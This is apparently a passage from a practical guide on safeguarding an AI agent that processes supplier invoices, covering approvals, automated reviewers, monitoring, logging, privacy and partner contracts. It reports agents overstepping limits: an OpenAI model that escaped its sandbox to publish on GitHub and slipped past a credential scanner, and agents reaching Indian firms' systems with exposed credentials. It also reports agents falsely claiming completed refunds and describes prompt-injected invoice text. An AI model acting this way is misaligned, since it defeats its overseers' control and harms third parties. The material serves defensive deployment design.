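Coding agents have a similar problem with scripts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". Approving this routine-looking command authorises any code in the file. The study examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request contained too little information, typically because it showed the command instead of its effects on the files.

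#### When the agent writes the summary

The clerk's check is also weak if she relies on the agent's own summary. If the agent has matched the invoice to the wrong order, it will describe that order, and its summary will seem consistent. A fraudster's hidden text can also make the agent write that the new account "matches our records". The program in step 3 therefore takes its facts from the company's systems. The agent's note can appear below them, labelled as the agent's.

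Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can send proposed actions to a second model for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tools' results, the reviewer became worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's request.

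#### Arranging the evidence

Correct facts can still be hard to use if the screen arranges them badly. A payment of €1,840 looks routine in a list, but much less routine beside a note that someone changed the supplier's account yesterday. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions about an agent's proposals. Two of the screens showed the same facts, including the company's policy and the agent's earlier actions, but one listed those actions by time while the other linked them to their combined consequences.

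The manufacturer could copy this design with invented invoices before the trial. It should count both the bad payments the clerks approve and the legitimate ones they refuse, since a screen that makes people refuse everything is also useless.

#### What a refusal covers

A refusal has to cover other ways of reaching the same result, as well as the request itself. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary. In the invoice trial, a refusal should block the invoice number so that the agent cannot resubmit the same bill in two smaller parts.

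### The three-tier model in *Context Kubernetes*

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes a three-tier approval model for company agents, plus a group of excluded actions. The last column of the table below applies the model to the invoice trial.

| Tier | How approval works | Mouzouni's examples | In the invoice trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | None needed | Reading context, drafting documents | Reading an order, drafting a payment |
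| Soft approval | The user confirms in the agent's own interface | Sending an internal message | Asking the purchasing department about a missing order |
| Strong approval | The user confirms through a separate channel, with a second login factor or a biometric check | Signing a contract, financial actions | Paying a new payee or more than €500 |
| Excluded | The agent cannot even ask | Dismissing an employee | Deleting a log entry |

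The model also requires that an agent can always do less than the person it works for, and that no action needs weaker approval when the agent takes it than when that person does. Financial actions need strong approval under the model, so letting the agent make payments of up to €500 without a person's approval would not fit it. The manufacturer would have to justify that exception with the checks in its payment program.

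For strong approval, the channel must be outside the agent's execution environment, the agent must be unable to read it or write to it, and the approver must use a separate authentication factor. An app on the clerk's own phone could qualify, but a browser window that the agent controls could not.

#### The survey of four platforms

Mouzouni checked the published security documentation of four large agent platforms against these conditions. All four let a person approve actions, but none met all the conditions.

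| Platform | How a person approves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | By answering an email | The answer returns to the workflow, where later steps of the agent can read it |
| Salesforce Agentforce | By taking over after the agent escalates | This happens in the same conversation channel |
| AWS Bedrock | By confirming through the programming interface | The confirmation returns in the same session as the agent's other traffic |
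| Google Vertex AI | By confirming in the development kit | The kit adds the confirmed request to the model's next input |

None of the four required a separate authentication factor for the approval itself. AWS came closest in another respect, with rules that run outside the agent's code and that the agent cannot bypass. But these rules can only allow or deny an action, not send it to a person for approval.

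The survey is weaker evidence than the table may suggest. Mouzouni worked alone, using vendors' documents from early 2026, and did not try to forge an approval on any platform. An agent that can read the clerk's "yes" may not be able to write one, so a platform may fail the second condition without letting agents approve their own actions. Read access matters more when the approval depends on a secret code, which an agent could copy. Mouzouni also works for Cohorte AI, which publishes the competing prototype.

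The evidence for the prototype is similarly limited. The prototype passed all eight tests of its approval channel, rejecting 100 wrong codes as well as reused and expired ones, but the tests only simulated the separate channel. In five invented attacks on a fictional consulting firm, ordinary role permissions blocked four and the three-tier model blocked all five. The fifth was an email containing confidential prices. It counted as blocked because the three-tier model required strong approval for it, so in practice the result would depend on whether the approver noticed the prices.

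A company can set up a separate approval channel without waiting for its agent platform to improve. The manufacturer's bank or payment system may already have a release function with its own login and phone code. If the agent has no access to that function, the clerk can use it as the separate channel.

### How many requests a clerk can handle

Suppose the manufacturer used a looser set-up in which the agent made four changes per invoice: saving the extracted figures, creating the draft, attaching a note and filing the email. If the clerk had to approve every change, 100 invoices a day would mean 400 requests. At 20 seconds each, they would take her about 2 hours and 13 minutes. In 20 seconds she can read a line and click, but she is unlikely to have time to open the PDF and compare it with the order.

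If she approved only new payees, changed bank details and payments above €500, she might get 10 requests a day. At three minutes each, they would take 30 minutes, a little under a quarter of the time, and each request would get nine times as much attention.

The figure of 10 depends on about nine in ten invoices being small and coming from known suppliers. The manufacturer should check this against last year's records. The figure also leaves out the daily cap of €2,000. If the other 90 payments averaged €200, they would total €18,000, and the clerk would have to extend the cap eight times a day. The manufacturer could accept these extra checks, or set a higher cap and accept a larger possible loss.

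### Does approval become a formality?

Critics of approval points object that people soon approve whatever appears on the screen. The approvals then interrupt work and create a record of human oversight, but give the company little protection. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, because they have used coding agents with frequent permission requests for some time.

#### What the measurements show

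Anthropic initially reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 20 seconds per request, the clerk who receives 400 requests a day would reach her fiftieth after about 17 minutes of reviewing.

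The testers had less reason to be careful than the clerk would, because they worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, while she would be releasing her employer's money. Anthropic also used the result to promote its automated reviewer. Still, the setting alone can't easily explain the low rate, since the testers knew that someone was evaluating them.

People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who decided on each action as it came up approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the agent's task, or 40.3%. An approval step that lets through that many would still be a poor safeguard for payments.

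In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described giving up on reviewing requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company that wants to relax approval requirements as trust grows should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as proof that the agent is reliable.

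Many people also switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 80 reports in which actions went through under automatic approval. At Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The clerk's screen should have no "don't ask again" button.

#### Fewer requests

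The simplest reply to the objection is to ask for approval less often and about things that matter. Anthropic's users accepted nearly all requests about single actions but rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. People may examine plans more closely because plans come up less often and explain more. But they may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the gap only suggests closer review.

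A company can reduce the number of approval requests by writing rules in advance about what the agent can do, but these rules may block less overreach than deciding on each action. In the first sample of 94 people in the study of user-written policies, they blocked 25 percentage points less. Only 16 of those people wrote rules, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between 10 and 40 points.

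This may happen because users write rules that are too broad. About 43% of Claude Code users had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Someone who knows the payment system, rather than a busy clerk, should therefore write the manufacturer's rules, and a colleague should test them on old invoices, including some known frauds.

#### A second approver

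A company can also require two people to agree. If each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%.

The real figure could well be lower, because each person may rely on the other to check. Two approvers are more useful if they check different things. For a new payee, the clerk could compare the invoice with the order while a colleague phones the supplier on a number from an old contract. This takes too long for every payment but is reasonable for a few a week.

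The cyber agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. However, agents that run on the same model may share blind spots.

#### Automated review

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model makes most of the approval decisions. Ordinary rules allow edits inside the project folder and harmless actions such as reading files. The model reviews the rest in two stages. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the action. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

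The slower check reduced false alarms on ordinary work from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also increased the share of missed actions among those that went too far from 6.6% to 17%. The table gives the error rates for the whole process.

| Test | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that exceeded what the user had asked for | 52 | 17% missed |
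| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed, against 86.4% by the testers |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for an office agent, because those cases came from real work. There were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In the invoice trial, a reviewer might take "settle the supplier's account" as permission to pay an invoice that the company disputes.

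In the test with paid testers, the testers added almost nothing to the automated reviewer. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only six that the reviewer allowed. Together, they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the modes themselves and may have used them for different work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

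Results can be far worse when the user's permission is unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which never reach the reviewing model. Such ambiguous scenarios are probably much rarer in daily work, but they resemble the cases where a company most needs a second opinion.

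If an automated reviewer with a false alarm rate of 0.4% checked all 2,000 of the invoice agent's daily tool calls, it would wrongly stop about eight a day. That is tolerable, but the rate comes from programming work and could be very different for invoices. The manufacturer could use automated review for the freer agent at the drafting stage, where the clerk still sees any errors the reviewer misses. A person should still approve new payees and changed bank details. Anthropic says its auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

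The company should also check which mode its agent uses. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026 and planned to extend it to business customers. An administrator can lock the setting for the whole organisation so that a vendor update does not remove an approval step the company relies on.

#### Measuring the clerk's attention

To check whether its approvals have become a formality, the manufacturer could occasionally place invented bad requests in the queue, such as a payment to an account number that is one digit different from the one on record, and count how often the clerk refuses them. The payment program must recognise these requests and never pay them. The manufacturer should tell the clerk that it runs such tests, and should use the results to improve the screen or reduce the number of requests, not to punish the clerk. A clerk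 who fears punishment may refuse anything unusual.

Approval works only if it comes before the agent acts. An alert after a payment, which the next section covers, may help the company recover the money, but by then the supplier or fraudster has it.

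## Monitoring and logging what the agent does

In the invoice trial, a person approves perhaps 10 of the agent's actions a day. Most of its 2,000 daily tool calls go ahead without anyone looking at them. The company therefore needs a log of what the agent did, and monitoring that searches it for trouble, ideally while the task is still running.

### What one record should contain

OpenAI recommends recording, at a minimum, who started the task, which agent acted, the tool action and its destination, the policy and approvals that applied, the result, and the material effect. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine gives a similar list. For riskier decisions, it also recommends recording enough context to show why the system permitted the action.

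The table shows a complete record for the €1,840 carton payment from the previous section. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | Accounts clerk, staff number 112, at 08:32; task 0417 | Harness |
| Agent identity | Invoice agent, version 1.4, running copy 2 | Harness |
| Tool call | Propose payment: supplier 2071, invoice 88213, €1,840, at 09:14 | Harness |
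| Destination | Payment system, reached with a credential valid until 09:29 | Access gateway |
| Access decision | Allowed, as the first proposal for this invoice | Access gateway |
| Rule applied | Payments above €500 need approval; payment held | Payment system |
| Approval | Clerk 112 at 10:02, confirmed with a phone code; details unchanged since | Payment system |
| Result returned to the agent | "Proposal received, waiting for approval" | Harness |
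| Actual effect | €1,840 left the company's account at 10:03 for the supplier's account on record | Payment system |
| Evidence | References to the PDF, the order and the contract clause | Harness |

The last fields show why the result and the effect need separate entries. The agent received its answer at 09:14, but the money moved 49 minutes later. A log of only the agent's side would end with a proposal on hold and would not show that the money moved.

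Every system should include the task number in its log entries, and the systems' clocks should be synchronised. Otherwise an investigator would have to work out which of the day's 2,000 tool calls led to a particular payment. The systems should also log the requests they refuse, because several refusals in a row may be the first sign that something is wrong. OpenAI wants responders to be able to distinguish unsafe attempts that a control blocked from unauthorised effects that occurred.

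Saving the model's full input on every request would make the log needlessly large. The harness usually resends the growing context each time, so an invoice that takes 20 tool calls could leave nearly 20 copies of the same PDF in the log. The manufacturer can instead store each document once and refer to it by number.

### What the harness, the gateway and the payment system see

An access gateway sits between the agent and the company's systems and allows or refuses each request. The gateway, the harness and the payment system each capture only part of what happens.

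| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the text the agent read, its tool calls, the replies and any reason it gave | What a script did after it started, and whether the effect really happened |
| Access gateway | Which identity asked for what, and whether the gateway allowed it | Actions that took another route, and the reason for a request |
| Affected system | What changed, when, and under which credential | Which email or instruction led to the change |

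OpenAI also recommends keeping records from the machine the agent runs on, which can show the machine's state when the agent acted. All these records should be stored where the agent cannot change them.

The affected system's record matters because agents sometimes report success when nothing has happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. In one example, an agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database held no such refund. Agents made false claims like this in 616 conversations, about 6% of the total. These claims made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. The telecoms tasks may have differed in other ways too,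 so the check may not explain the whole gap.

The agent's stated reasoning belongs in the log, but it is incomplete evidence of why the agent acted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend flagging discrepancies between agents' stated intentions and their actions. Every evening in the invoice trial, a short program could compare the agent's list of finished invoices with the drafts in the payment system.

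### Three kinds of detection

#### Fixed rules

A fixed rule raises an alert whenever a record meets a condition that someone has written down. The manufacturer might start with these:

- The gateway refuses a request.
- Two payments have the same invoice number.
- A payment goes to an account that changed in the last 30 days.
- The agent's own permissions change.

Such rules are cheap and fast, and the person who receives an alert can see what caused it. But they catch only what their author anticipated. In the cyber agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and a rule that searches for unknown users would find nothing.

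#### Departures from normal behaviour

The second approach compares the agent's current work with its past work. Infosecurity Magazine suggests looking for unusual applications, times, volumes or sequences. If an invoice normally takes about 20 tool calls, one that takes 90 is worth reviewing, even though no rule forbids it.

Unusual behaviour often has an innocent cause, such as a rush of invoices at the end of the year, and harmful behaviour can look normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested how well a run's length indicates failure. It used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, where guessing scores 0.5. Length scored 0.74 on airline tasks, where failing agents tended to work longer before giving up, but 0.46 on retail tasks.

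A detector that measured how far the model's internal states were from those in successful runs did better, scoring 0.79 overall. The manufacturer couldn't use it with most commercial models, because their providers do not expose those states. The test agents were also weak, succeeding in only 64 of 660 runs, so the exact scores may not apply to current models.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) likewise reports that standard anomaly detection misses the context and structure that make an agent's plan valid. A new trial also has no history to compare against. The manufacturer could build one from the drafts, adding each only after the clerk has checked it against the order, so that early mistakes are not treated as normal.

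#### A model that reviews the sequence

The third kind of monitor uses a language model to check whether the agent is staying within its limits, given the task and the sequence of actions. *TrajAD* (2026) argues for checking the whole run because some faults, such as endless loops and redundant actions, are made up of steps that each seem plausible.

Suppose the manufacturer gave the freer drafting agent access to all the contracts and a tool for answering suppliers' questions. The packaging supplier then asks when it will be paid and whether its prices are competitive.

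| Step | Why it looks harmless by itself |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the supplier's email | Reading the mailbox is its job |
| It searches the contracts for "cartons" | It often looks up carton prices |
| It opens a rival supplier's contract | Its role covers every contract |
| It saves a short price comparison | It may write in the drafts folder |
| It sends the comparison to the packaging supplier | It may answer suppliers' questions |

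Together, these steps disclose a rival's confidential prices. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) describes a shorter leak, in which an agent reads a file and then sends an email. In the invoice example, a reviewer who knows the task could object at the third step, because the email has nothing to do with the rival's contract. A monitor that can pause the agent then still has two steps in which to prevent the leak. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it is better suited to audits and investigations.

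The reviewing model needs context. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that Claude Code's automated reviewer missed, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. For the invoice agent, the context should at least include which supplier the task concerns and whether a recipient is outside the company.

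Models are much less reliable at judging whether a task succeeded. Advani tried five models with five styles of prompt, and none scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, mainly because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program trained on word frequencies scored 0.83. The manufacturer can check whether a task succeeded directly in the payment system, and so can use the reviewing model mainly to check whether the agent exceeded its task.

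### Why OpenAI paused a model in internal use

OpenAI began reviewing whole sequences of actions after problems with one of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work unaided for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It also behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

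In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post results only to the company's internal Slack, but the model instead followed the competition's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

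In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the attempt contained a login token. The model then got around the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. It said openly, both to its user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this.

OpenAI paused access to the model because of such incidents. It turned them into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

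Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. In one of these minor cases, a model tried unsuccessfully, and without good reason, to log in to other employees' computing environments. A company running an office trial might well take such an attempt more seriously.

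OpenAI says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access returned. It gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, and no outsider has checked the result. The replays were also imperfect because the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing again. The account is good evidence that monitored, limited use can reveal problems that earlier tests miss, but it is weak evidence of how many problems the new monitor would catch.

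### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Suppose 2 of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily tool calls are harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day, it produces

- 0.80 × 2 = 1.6 true alerts, and
- 0.01 × 1,998 ≈ 20 false alerts.

Only 1.6 of about 21.6 alerts are real, or about 7%. In general, if p is the share of calls that are harmful, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless calls it flags, then

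share of alerts that are real = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When the agent makes two harmful calls a day, 7% of the monitor's alerts flag a harmful call. A clerk who dismisses every alert is then right 13 times out of 14, so dismissing them could easily become a habit. If the agent makes only one harmful call in a five-day week, the share drops below 1%, even though the monitor is no worse.

Published scores for monitors can therefore be misleading. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more harmful cases than real use does, and that companies set a monitor's sensitivity according to how many alerts they can review. If the clerk has time for 10 false alerts a day, the monitor can flag at most about 0.5% of harmless calls.

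A vendor's score may also be too high if the vendor trained and tested the monitor on examples from the same tasks. When Zavrak put different tasks in the training and test sets, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.64. Before relying on the monitor, the manufacturer should ask whether the vendor separated the tasks this way, and should run the monitor on its own old invoices.

If a monitor with a 1% false-alert rate per call pauses the whole task at every alert, it interrupts more than 1% of tasks. With 20 calls per invoice and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so about 18 of the day's 100 invoices would stop. False alerts tend to cluster, which lowers that number somewhat. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents that leak information, a 5% false-alert rate per call would have flagged 69% of runs if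 errors were independent, but the detector flagged 59%.

#### What a second check changes

Suppose every alert goes to a second check, which keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| Average per day | First monitor | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1.6 | 1.44 |
| False alerts | 20 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 7% | 42% |
| Harmful calls missed | 0.4 | 0.56 |
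| Review time at three minutes per alert | 65 minutes | 10 minutes |

The clerk saves almost an hour a day, but about three more harmful calls go unnoticed in a month of 20 working days. The company could reduce that number by having someone review a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

The two-stage reviewer in Claude Code, described in the previous section, makes a similar trade-off. If Anthropic's error rates for the two stages held for the invoice agent, the second stage would raise the share of alerts that are real from about 1% to 17%.

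As with two human approvers, a second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. For example, a program could check whether the account and amount match the records. For alerts that no program can settle, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review. The clerk would start with the most suspicious invoice and work down the list as time allows.

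Some alerts need prompt review. For example, a payment to a recently changed account should stay on hold until someone has looked at it. A later section covers how to respond when an alert turns out to be real.

### The privacy cost of the log

A detailed log can become a second copy of the shared mailbox and the contracts folder. It may contain a colleague's note about sick leave, a supplier's bank details or a confidential price, and the people who maintain logs are often not allowed to read contracts. If a language model reviews the log, the model's provider may receive this information too.

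OpenAI advises minimising or redacting sensitive content while keeping the references and decisions that investigators need. The record of the carton payment does this by citing the contract clause without copying its text. An investigator who is allowed to open the contract can read the clause there.

Redaction can make detection worse, though. In Zavrak's tests, detectors that were given only the tool's name, a code for its inputs and the length of its response had an AUROC of about 0.64, compared with over 0.89 when they were given the content. The carton record contains more information than those detectors had, including the amount, the destination and the rule applied, but a monitor still cannot detect a rival's price in a message if the software has already removed the price.

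The manufacturer can have the monitor read the full text while the task is running, then store the monitor's decision and delete most of the text soon afterwards. It can also replace each bank account number in the log with a code calculated using a secret key. Two payments to the same account will show the same code, but someone who reads the log will not learn the number. An ordinary hash would be weaker protection, because an attacker could hash likely account numbers until one matched.

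Access and retention should depend on how sensitive the material is. The retention periods in this example are invented, and the company should check them against the law and its contracts.

| Material | Who may read it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of tool calls, approvals and effects, without message text | The trial's administrator and security staff | One year after the trial |
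| Full text that the model received and wrote | Two named investigators, who must record a reason | 30 days, or until an open investigation ends |
| Codes that stand for account numbers | Security staff; only the investigators can use the key | One year after the trial |
| The payments themselves | Accounts staff, in the accounting system | As long as accounting law requires |

If a duplicate payment is found six months later, after the full text has been deleted at 30 days, investigators may no longer be able to see everything the agent had read. They will still know which rule allowed the payment and which invoice it concerned. Keeping all the text for years would help in that rare case, but theft of the log would then expose many more staff and suppliers. The deletion also has to cover backups and any copies held by the monitoring provider.

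Staff should know before the trial what the log records about them and who can read it. The log shows when the clerk started work, how long she took over each approval and which mistakes she made. If managers use it to judge her performance, she may avoid the agent or hesitate to report its errors. The manufacturer should therefore state in writing that the log may be used only for security, investigation and evaluation of the trial. It should also record every search of the full text to check whether people follow that rule.

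## What must be settled with partners before the trial

Restricting who can read the log protects partners only if the company had the right to give the agent their data. A company can hold a partner's data without having that right. The packaging supplier, for example, disclosed its prices so that the manufacturer could order and pay for cartons, and the contract may forbid any other use.

A company has both legal and contractual duties to its partners. A legal duty, such as protecting the personal data in a supplier's email, applies even if no contract mentions it. A partner can release the company from a contractual duty, but it cannot waive the rights of the people named in its emails. Some steps are only good practice, such as telling a supplier about a trial when neither law nor contract requires it.

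### Mapping the partner data the agent can reach

In its 2026 guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) tells companies to document where data flows and which outside parties each system involves. *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, from the consultancy McKinsey, likewise recommends recording the model, hosting location and data sources for every agent, including those in pilots.

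The map should start from what the agent's credentials open, because the description of its task will be much narrower. For the invoice trial, it might look like this:

| Place | Partner data there | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Invoices, price negotiations, names and phone numbers | Old threads that colleagues forwarded for another reason |
| Contracts folder | Prices, discounts and delivery terms | A few contracts with much stricter confidentiality clauses |
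| Purchase orders | Quantities and prices | Comment fields that quote a rival's offer |
| Code and settings | A payment connector written by an IT contractor | The contractor may own the code, and the settings may name its servers |
| Credentials in supplied files | A portal password in a supplier's welcome letter | The password opens the supplier's system |
| Links into partners' systems | A supplier's portal for delivery notes | The same login may also show other records |
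| Copies | The agent's notes, search indexes, logs and the provider's records | Copies can outlast the original file |

The permissions described earlier keep the agent away from most of this. The map is still necessary because someone has to decide what to permit and the trial may widen later. It should also include agents that staff try out informally. The UK Information Commissioner's Office warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* that such experiments can quickly lead to unexpected uses of personal data.

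### The Indian cases of October 2026

On 15 October 2026, the Indian government's cyber emergency team, CERT-In, issued an advisory about AI agents after several model providers told it that their models had accessed live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the models read business records, including personal data and confidential material, without any of the affected organisations noticing. They got in through credentials and connection settings left exposed in application settings, public code repositories and cloud roles with too many permissions. Agents in separate operations found and reused the same exposed credential.

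The Indian Express describes two of the cases. In one, agents working with information supplied by an American company exceeded the limits of their task and reached systems linked to an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, which did backend work for that company. The newspaper does not specify whether the information contained a password, a server address or some other lead. In the other, agents found an Indian company's passwords stored in plain text.

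CERT-In did not name the AI developers or the affected organisations. An unnamed senior government official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed the models and that the damage was relatively limited. Neither company responded before publication, so that official is the only source for their involvement in these cases. The newspaper also names no source for the details of the Noida case.

Like the earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, these cases come from developers' research and evaluation, but they show that a map of only direct partners can be incomplete. The Noida firm was a contractor of the company that supplied the information. In the invoice trial, the equivalent might be the packaging supplier's web host, whose address and password appear in a file the supplier once sent.

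The manufacturer should search supplied files for credentials before the agent can open them, remove any it finds, and tell the partner to replace those credentials. It should not test whether they still work, since that would mean logging in to someone else's system. The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data* reports CERT-In's advice to define which systems and actions are in scope for each task and "treat everything else as out of scope". CERT-In also advises enforcing these limits with network controls.

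### What the confidentiality clause allows

Company prices are usually not personal data, so a supplier's main protection is its contract. Suppose the packaging supplier's contract contains this invented clause:

> The buyer may use the supplier's prices only to order and pay for goods. It may disclose them only to employees and professional advisers who need them for that purpose.

The first sentence limits what the information can be used for. An agent that checks a real carton invoice helps the manufacturer pay for goods, so this use probably complies, even though the manufacturer is also evaluating the agent. Copying 200 old contracts into a test set to compare three vendors' agents would be much harder to justify, because it would not help the manufacturer order or pay for anything.

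The second sentence limits the recipients. If the model runs on the manufacturer's own machines, no outsider receives the prices. If an outside provider runs it, the harness sends the contract's text to a company that is neither an employee nor a professional adviser. The manufacturer might argue that it already stores its contracts with a cloud company and nobody has ever objected. That may be a good argument if the contract elsewhere allows IT service providers bound to secrecy. Otherwise, the manufacturer may have been breaking the clause for years.

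Withholding the contracts from the agent does not fully solve the problem, because the invoices also show the price. Under this clause, the manufacturer has to ask the supplier, run the model itself, or leave that supplier's invoices to the clerk. A lawyer should read the actual wording, including any duty to return or destroy information, because the trial will create new copies.

### The model provider's terms

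Even if a contract allows sharing with service providers, the manufacturer has to check what the model provider does with the text. It should read the terms for the exact product and account type it will use, because they may differ between consumer and business services.

| What to ask | Why it matters | An answer that would suit the invoice trial |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider keep what the model reads and writes? | A supplier's price could leak long after the task | It keeps no content, or deletes it after a short, fixed period, with all exceptions listed |
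| Does it use the text to train or improve models? | The provider would be using partners' data for its own purposes | No, and the contract rules it out |
| Where does it store and process the text? | Another country's authorities may be able to demand it | Named countries, including those where support staff can open it |
| Which other companies receive data? | Each one can have a breach of its own | A current list, with notice before any change |
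| Can the provider change its terms alone? | A permitted use could become a forbidden one during the trial | No change during the trial without the manufacturer's agreement |

The retention question matters more when one model serves several departments. AEPD points out that the model's logs can then combine personal data from all the departments' work. It recommends zero data retention for such shared components, which means they record each request's source and type but not its content. The company can keep the content it needs in its own separate log for each kind of work. This would suit the invoice trial, whose log already has its own access rules and deletion dates.

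A provider that stores data in the EU may still be subject to another country's laws and face orders from its government. The EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection authorities, advises considering this before signing a contract. A contract may allow the provider to depart from the customer's instructions if a government orders it to, but that clause does not release the provider from its duties under EU law.

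A breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers illustrates the fourth question. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) reports that an attacker copied data about OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, a web analytics company. The data included account names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said that no prompts or access keys leaked, so a supplier's contract sent to a model in a prompt would not have been exposed. But the stolen details could help a fraudster write a convincing message to the administrator who manages the agent's account.

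AEPD tells companies to keep reviewing the terms of online services, because providers often change them unilaterally, sometimes along with the service itself. The manufacturer could save a dated copy of each provider's terms, assign someone to read every change notice, and keep the agent switched off if a new term conflicts with a supplier's contract.

### The terms of connected platforms

An agent may also use services whose owners have not agreed to the trial. Suppose the packaging supplier has a portal where named employees of its customers can download delivery notes, and the portal's terms forbid automated access. If the agent signs in as the clerk, the manufacturer breaks those terms, even though the clerk may download the same notes herself.

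An agent can also accept new terms. AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack, in exchange for access to a service. The invoice agent might click "I agree" to open a delivery note and so allow the portal's owner to reuse the clerk's data. AEPD suggests limiting agents to a catalogue of approved services. For each service, the manufacturer could record whether the terms allow automated access and who may accept changes to them. If the terms are unclear, the supplier could email its delivery notes instead.

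### Personal data and the GDPR

The EU's main law on personal data is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data means information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes the name of a supplier's salesperson and a self-employed electrician's bank account details, but normally not the price of a carton. The GDPR has no general exemption for trials, so its duties apply from the first real email the agent handles.

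#### Who is the controller and who is the processor
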